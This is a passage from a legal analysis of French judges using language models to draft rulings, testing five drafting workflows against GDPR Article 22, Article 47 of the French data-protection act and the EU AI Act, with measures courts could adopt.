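All these remedies depend on the landlord knowing that a model was involved. *Intelligence artificielle générative et vigilance déontologique dans l'exercice professionnel des magistrats* lists seven good practices, but telling the parties that a judge has used AI is not among them. One of the seven is about informing litigants of the risks they run if they put confidential documents into a public chatbot themselves.

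The Conseil d'État has promised to publish a list of the AI systems it has developed, with their purposes and the human checks on them, and to give outsiders access to technical documentation not covered by secrecy. If it uses AI in administrative documents such as letters or certificates, it has promised to tell recipients how it did so and confirm that a person checked the content. That promise does not mention judgments, and the French duty to label individual decisions that rest on an algorithm covers only administrative decisions. Someone could therefore be told that AI helped to write the letter announcing a hearing, but not that it helped to write the ruling.

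European law will not necessarily close this gap. From December 2027 the AI Act will require courts to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. But the Conseil d'État has excluded high-risk systems, and the Cour de cassation's working group expected most uses to fall outside the category. A court that uses a system outside the category avoids the paperwork for high-risk systems and does not have to give the parties this notice. The GDPR's right to an explanation doesn't help either, because a litigant must first show that the decision was solely automated.

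The founding principles in the Council of Europe's CEPEJ guidelines on generative AI include transparency, access to a human judge, and the rule that a model's output never binds the court. Guidelines of this kind do not give litigants a right to disclosure.

For now, a French litigant will usually find out by accident that a judge used a language model, from a false citation or a sentence of the model's output that the judge forgot to delete. The litigant's lawyer could also ask at the hearing whether the judge intends to use one. The judge could answer without revealing anything about the deliberations, which would not have begun, but no clear rule requires an answer.

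## Five ways of drafting a ruling, tested against both bans

If a judge gave an honest account of how they use a language model, it would usually describe one of five ways of working.

| Workflow | What the model does | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Improves the style of finished reasons | Decides the case and writes the reasons |
| Reasons only | Writes reasons for a given result | Decides the result and checks the text |
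| Summary | Condenses the file | Decides from the summary |
| Full draft | Writes the reasons and the operative part | Edits the draft and signs it |
| Bulk signing | Writes everything | Signs many drafts together without studying the files |

No court has applied Article 22 or Article 47 to any of these ways of drafting, so this section has to rely on the wording of the two articles, the European guidelines on human involvement, and the rulings on credit scores and drivers' accounts.

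One test case is the €900 deposit. In the other, a father asks a family court to let his nine-year-old daughter live with him every other week. The mother objects that he misses handovers and loses his temper, and he replies that she blocks his calls. The file contains 900 text messages and a social worker's report. Under Article 373-2-11 of the French Civil Code, the judge must consider, among other things, whether each parent can fulfil their own duties and respect the other's rights. The custody ruling therefore has to assess behaviour, which is a condition for the ban in the first paragraph of Article 47 to apply, whereas the judge in the deposit case may only have to find a fact.

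In the next table, *clear* means that the wording and the guidance point to one answer. *Arguable* means that both sides have a serious case but one is stronger, and *unsettled* means that neither case is clearly stronger.

| Workflow | Article 22 and Article 47, second paragraph (both cases) | Article 47, first paragraph (deposit) | Article 47, first paragraph (custody) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing | Lawful (clear) | Not covered (clear) | Lawful (clear) |
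| Reasons only | Lawful if the judge fixed every order (clear) | Not covered (arguable) | Unsettled if the model adds its own view of a parent |
| Summary | Lawful (arguable) | Not covered (arguable) | Unsettled if the model adds its own view of a parent |
| Full draft | Lawful if the judge really reviews the case (arguable) | Not covered (arguable) | Breach if the ruling relies on the model's view of a parent (arguable) |
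| Bulk signing | Breach unless the people affected have consented (clear) | Not covered (arguable) | Breach (arguable) |

The second paragraph of Article 47 gives the same results as Article 22 because both depend on whether a person really decided. It therefore doesn't matter whether the case is about a rental deposit or a child, except when a court relies on consent. The first paragraph of Article 47 probably doesn't cover the deposit case because the judge evaluates documents and damage. That could change if the judge relied on a model's description of the tenant as careless to find that the tenant had scratched the floor.

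### Polishing and reasons written to order

Polishing is safe as long as the meaning stays the same. Suppose the judge writes that the landlord "has not shown who scratched the floor" and the model changes this to "the tenant did not scratch the floor". The tenant still gets €900, but the judgment now states as fact something nobody proved. In the custody case, "the father missed six handovers" might become "the father proved unreliable", which turns a count into an opinion about his character. Neither change makes the decision automated, and the judge can quickly undo both if the model's edits are highlighted.

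A judge who asks the model only for reasons has also made the decision, provided that they decided every part of it. The judge may type that the tenant gets the €900 back, and the model may add that the landlord must pay €300 towards the tenant's legal costs. If the judge signs without noticing, the €300 order is arguably a solely automated decision inside an otherwise human judgment. In the custody case, the judge may decide that the girl will live with her mother and leave the model to fill in the father's weekends and holidays, which could be the most important part of the ruling for him.

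Reasons written after the outcome can also hide why the judge chose it. Suppose the judge rules against the father because he was rude at the hearing. The model, which has no information about the hearing, writes two pages about the girl's school and the distance between the two homes. The father will then appeal against reasons that played no part in the decision. Judges could always write such reasons themselves, but a model makes it almost effortless. Article 22 does not help the father, because a person chose the outcome, even if for a bad reason.

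The first paragraph of Article 47 is harder to apply here. It prohibits an automated evaluation of personality as the *fondement* (basis) of the ruling, and that word can mean either what persuaded the judge or the grounds that the judgment states. A judge might ask a model which parent is more stable, follow its answer, and then have it write reasons that don't mention that evaluation. Another judge might decide alone but sign reasons in which the model has added that the father has "an impulsive character".

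The rule's purpose is best served if either the stated grounds or the judge's motives can be enough for a breach. If only the stated grounds counted, a court could escape the ban by deleting a sentence, and if only motives counted, a judgment could openly rely on a forbidden evaluation as long as the judge had already decided. A French court would find the remark about the father's character much more easily than the hidden question, because it reviews the written reasons. It would still have to decide whether anybody intended the model to evaluate him.

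The EU AI Act uses a different test from the two bans. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a page of draft examples, exempts editing that changes only style, but classifies as high-risk a system that analyses a case and drafts the reasoning. A judge who decides the outcome and then has such a system write the reasons can comply with both bans, but the court and its supplier will have the full set of high-risk duties from December 2027.

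### When a summary settles the case

If a summary of the deposit file leaves out the scratches listed in the first inventory, the judge will believe that they appeared during the tenancy and will reason correctly from that mistaken belief that the tenant must pay.

The tenant could argue that the European guidelines expect a reviewer to consider all the relevant data, and that the model determined which data the judge saw. The landlord could reply that the summary named no winner and that the judge interpreted the law, weighed the facts and was free to open the file. The landlord's argument is stronger when the summary leaves the disputed points open. A useful test is whether a competent judge could have reached either result from the summary alone. A summary stating that the tenant damaged the floor fails this test because it in effect determines the result.

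The summary that accidentally leaves out the first inventory also fails this test, but an accidental omission probably does not turn a judge's ruling into a solely automated decision. If it did, almost any serious mistake in a machine's summary would do the same, while the same mistake by a clerk never would. The tenant may have a better argument under ordinary procedure. If the tenant's written submissions relied on the first inventory and the judgment does not address that point, the Cour de cassation may overturn it for inadequate reasons, whether or not the tenant knows that a model was involved.

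The European Commission makes a similar distinction between organising evidence and evaluating it. In its draft examples, a tool that builds a chronology and finds passages in the evidence is not high-risk, because it draws no conclusions. A tool that summarises hearing transcripts or selects the key arguments may be high-risk.

In the custody case, selecting evidence can amount to evaluating a person. Suppose 30 of the 900 messages are angry ones from the father, and a summary quotes 12 messages, all of them angry. The judge gets the impression of an angry man, although only one message in 30 supports it. The summary contains no adjective a lawyer could object to. The father could argue that the selection evaluated his temper, but the mother could answer that the instruction was only to shorten the file. Neither the wording of Article 47 nor any ruling settles this. A summary that clearly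 attributes the social worker's opinion is much safer, because a person made that evaluation.

### Editing a complete draft

A judge who edits a complete draft may review the case thoroughly or barely at all. According to a commentary on *SCHUFA* published by Mondaq, a website for legal articles, human intervention must be "based on real reflection and deliberation". In the deposit case, a judge meets that standard by comparing the draft with the whole file, even if nothing changes, but not by reading only the draft and improving ten sentences. De Cooman includes the role of human control among four controversies about Article 22. Whether a full draft complies is arguable even after a careful review, because a literal reading of *SCHUFA* could treat an influential draft as a decision.

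Carnat, who writes about generative AI in courtrooms, argues that language models make meaningful human control harder because they seem to act on their own initiative. One practical reason is that a credit score is calculated for a question somebody has already chosen, whereas a draft judgment also determines which questions come up. If the draft omits the question of who has to prove the damage, an editor can improve every paragraph and still miss the issue that decides the deposit case.

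The custody case adds the problem of personality. The Civil Code requires the judge to consider each parent's ability to respect the other's rights, so a proper draft has to discuss it, and a judge who types "write the judgment" is asking for that discussion even without mentioning personality. The winning parent could argue that the model assessed conduct rather than personality. This would be convincing for a sentence such as "the mother blocked 14 calls in March", but much less so for "the mother is controlling and unlikely to change".

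The judge cannot make the second sentence lawful by thinking carefully and agreeing with it, because the first paragraph of Article 47 has no exception for human review. The judge would have to delete the sentence and assess the mother from the evidence. Even then, her lawyer could argue that the judge had only reworded the model's opinion, which would be hard to disprove without a record of what the judge thought beforehand.

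Sentencing is the hardest case for this workflow. Article 132-1 of the French Criminal Code requires the court to set the sentence according to the circumstances of the offence and the offender's personality and material, family and social situation. A complete sentencing draft that complies with the law must therefore evaluate personality, so asking a model to write one means asking it to make that evaluation. The first paragraph of Article 95, which is identical to that of Article 47, seems to prohibit this. A defence lawyer would have a good argument that the ban had been breached even if the judge had heard the defendant for two hours and rewritten half the draft.

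### Signing in bulk

If a judge signs 60 model-drafted deposit judgments in an hour without opening the files, all 60 decisions are automated. Carefully reading six of them and finding no mistakes is useful quality control, but the other 54 are still automated decisions because Article 22 protects each person separately.

The defence is somewhat stronger in a series like the 400 cleaning-fee disputes, if a judge has personally ruled that the clause is invalid and a model only applies that ruling. But people also write the rules for speed cameras, and the European guidelines still treat the resulting fines as automated, so somebody has to check each lease.

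A court could not avoid the AI Act by dividing such a tool into modules either. In its draft examples, the European Commission describes a system for repetitive cases that groups the facts, finds similar rulings and suggests text for the decision. The grouping function alone could qualify for an exemption, but the Commission assesses the three functions together because their combined output may influence the result. It also classifies tools that draft small-claims decisions or payment orders as high-risk, with no exemption, because such tools come so close to the decision itself.

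Explicit consent could make bulk signing lawful under Article 22 and the second paragraph of Article 47. In the deposit case, the tenant and a private landlord would both have to consent, and either could still ask for a person to intervene. Consent is not a realistic option in the custody case, because the ruling also has legal effects for the nine-year-old daughter. She can hardly give valid consent to an automated judgment about where she will live, and the parents who would normally consent for her are the people in dispute. Even valid consent would not lift the ban in the first paragraph of Article 47. French rules on deliberation would remain an obstacle in both cases.

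### How a prompt gives a model its purpose

Most of the unsettled results depend on the word *destiné* ("intended"). A company that builds a general-purpose model does not intend it to evaluate a father in a custody case. If only the developer's intention counted, the first paragraph of Article 47 would hardly ever apply to an LLM.

The text does not support that reading. As AFCDP's *Protection des données personnelles Tome 3* reproduces it, Article 47 refers to *un traitement* (processing) intended to evaluate personality, and does not mention a product. The GDPR counts any operation on personal data as processing, so even a single question about one parent counts. Whoever asks the question or sets up the tool determines the purpose of that operation. The same model can therefore be used for a harmless task, such as translating a letter, and for forbidden processing.

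| Instruction to the model | Is the processing intended to evaluate personality? |
|---|---|
| List the handovers the father missed, with page numbers | No (clear) |
| Report what the social worker wrote about each parent | No, a person made the evaluation (arguable) |
| Summarise the file | Unsettled if the model adds its own opinion of a parent |
| Do the father's two accounts of 3 May contradict each other? | No, the model compares statements (arguable) |
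| Which parent is more truthful? | Yes (arguable) |
| How likely is the defendant to reoffend? | Yes (arguable) |
| Describe the defendant's character for the sentence | Yes (clear) |

The question about truthfulness is borderline because judges use "credibility" to describe both statements and people. A statement may lack credibility because a dated receipt contradicts it, which has little to do with personality, but whether someone is a truthful person is a question about a trait. For reoffending, a prosecutor could again argue that a forecast concerns an event rather than a trait. That argument is weaker for an LLM than for a statistical program, because the LLM will usually explain its forecast by describing the defendant as impulsive, remorseful or easily led.

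Article 3(12) of the AI Act instead defines a system's purpose by the use its provider intends. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret this broadly. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them.

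The guidelines are a non-binding draft about a different law, but a French court could reason in a similar way. If a ministry gave family judges a general assistant with no restrictions, it should expect them to use it to compare parents. It would have a much better defence if the software blocked such questions. This reasoning would not cover an evaluation that a model produces despite instructions to leave it out. A judge who knowingly relies on that evaluation has arguably given the processing its forbidden purpose, but the word "intended" more naturally refers to the purpose before the model produced the output.

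### What a court would have to do

Lazcoz and de Hert (2022) warn in *Humans in the GDPR and AIA governance of automated and algorithmic systems* that human intervention is "not a panacea" and want it better integrated into the regulatory system. For a court, that means organising work so that judges can really decide and can later show that they did.

In the table, *required in substance* means that no article names the measure but that a review would hardly count as meaningful without it.

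| Measure | Legal element it serves | Main cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record a provisional view before seeing the draft | A person's real influence on the outcome | Reading the file first uses up much of the time saved | Prudent |
| Keep the whole file open to the judge | Consideration of all relevant data | Digitising files and linking statements to pages | Required in substance |
| Allow enough time for each case | Review that is more than a token gesture | Fewer additional rulings | Required in substance, but any fixed minimum is only prudent |
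| Log prompts and changes | Proof of who decided, and of the purpose of the processing | Risk to the secrecy of deliberations | Some proof is required, but a full log is prudent |
| Test review with planted errors | Competence and effective review | Invented files and judges' time | Prudent |
| Tell the parties | Their ability to contest the decision | More challenges | Required for solely automated decisions, otherwise mostly prudent until December 2027 |

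A judge can record a provisional view in a very short note, such as "Tenant, €900. Scratches in first inventory, photographs undated." In a custody case, the note would also show that the judge had formed an opinion of the parents before the model produced one. The note should not bind judges, who must remain free to change their minds. It does not guarantee a good review, since people in the Spanish experiment gave up correct judgments after seeing wrong advice.

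A judge could also write the decision first, then have the model compare it with the file and list factual points the judge may have overlooked. The European Commission regards such a check as exempt from the high-risk rules if the tool does not suggest how to answer those points. The check also fits both bans well, because the judge has already decided and the points concern documents. In the deposit case, it might reveal the kind of error that a summary hides, namely that the judgment does not mention the first inventory.

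Access to the case file helps only if the judge uses it. Linking each statement in a summary to the relevant page makes invented facts easy to find, but it doesn't reveal omitted documents. The parties are better placed to notice those. If the court sent them the summary a week before the hearing, the tenant would immediately see that the first inventory was missing. The law does not clearly require courts to share an internal working document, and lawyers might argue over its wording, but in a small case sharing it would take little effort.

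A court is most likely to undermine its own rules by giving judges too little time per case. Suppose a judge spends 20 hours a week on 30 deposit cases, or 40 minutes on each. If drafts cut this to 20 minutes, the judge saves ten hours. But if the court then assigns 100 cases a week, the judge has only 12 minutes for each in the same 20 hours, which may not be enough to read the lease, the inventories and the letters. No law sets a minimum time, and an undisputed claim needs less than a disputed one. But a quota that makes it impossible to read the file would be strong evidence that the review was a formality.

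Courts, like other controllers, have a legal duty to keep some form of record. Article 57 of the French act, as AFCDP reproduces it, requires a controller to take suitable measures to ensure, and be able to demonstrate, that its processing complies with the law. The article does not require a log of every prompt, so a provisional note and a comparison between the draft and the signed text might be enough. In criminal matters, Article 25 of the directive requires logs of certain operations, such as consulting or altering data, but these would not necessarily show what a judge asked a model.

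A prompt such as "I lean towards the tenant, but the landlord seems honest" reveals part of the deliberation. A court could seal the log and let only a judicial supervisor or a higher court open it when a party has given concrete reasons for suspicion. It should also keep the log long enough, and the AI Act's six-month minimum may be too short. In a French civil case, the two-month time limit for appealing to the Cour de cassation normally starts only when the other side formally notifies the judgment, which can happen well after the ruling.

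Planted errors have to resemble the mistakes that matter. Invented precedents are easy to plant and fairly easy to catch, so a test should also include drafts that omit a decisive document and, for custody cases, drafts with a passing remark about a parent's character. Small tests give imprecise results. If a judge catches 14 of 20 errors, the catch rate is 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. With 70 out of 100, it narrows to between 60 and 78 per cent. A court could pool several judges' results to get a sample that large. The pooled results would measure whether its procedure works, but not whether a particular judge is careful.

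The duty to inform the parties has gaps. The GDPR requires a controller to disclose solely automated decisions and to say who receives personal data. The second requirement matters if an outside company runs the model, but a court could meet it by naming "service providers" without mentioning AI. A sentence disclosing the use of AI in the letter announcing the hearing would be much more useful.

Defendants in criminal cases have weaker rights. *Law Enforcement Directive Implementation Country Report* (FitzJean Ó Cobhthaigh and Le Querrec, 2026) lists what French law requires authorities to tell people in criminal matters. The list includes the purpose of the processing and the right to complain, but not the existence or logic of an automated decision. Article 111 of the French act leaves data in a criminal case file entirely to the Code of criminal procedure.

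The same report, by two lawyers who work with La Quadrature du Net, describes an October 2024 CNIL decision on a police database of criminal records. The CNIL found that information published online did not really reach prisoners or homeless people, and was unsuitable for minors. That decision did not concern courts, but a notice about AI on a court's website would have the same weakness. A prisoner awaiting sentence would need to get the notice on paper or hear about it from a lawyer.

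These measures help much less with the first paragraph of Article 47, which human review cannot satisfy. To comply with that paragraph, a court needs a rule against asking a model about a person's character, truthfulness or risk of reoffending, and judges have to disregard any such remarks a model makes unasked. Software can easily block the most obvious questions, although it will also block some innocent ones.

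A court that is unsure about a tool could ask the CNIL for an opinion before introducing it. Under Article 8 of the French act, the CNIL answers such requests from public authorities and, where appropriate, from courts. It may also submit observations to any court hearing a dispute about the act. When a parent or defendant first invokes Article 47, the CNIL could therefore explain how it reads the word "intended", even though it has no power to investigate the judge.
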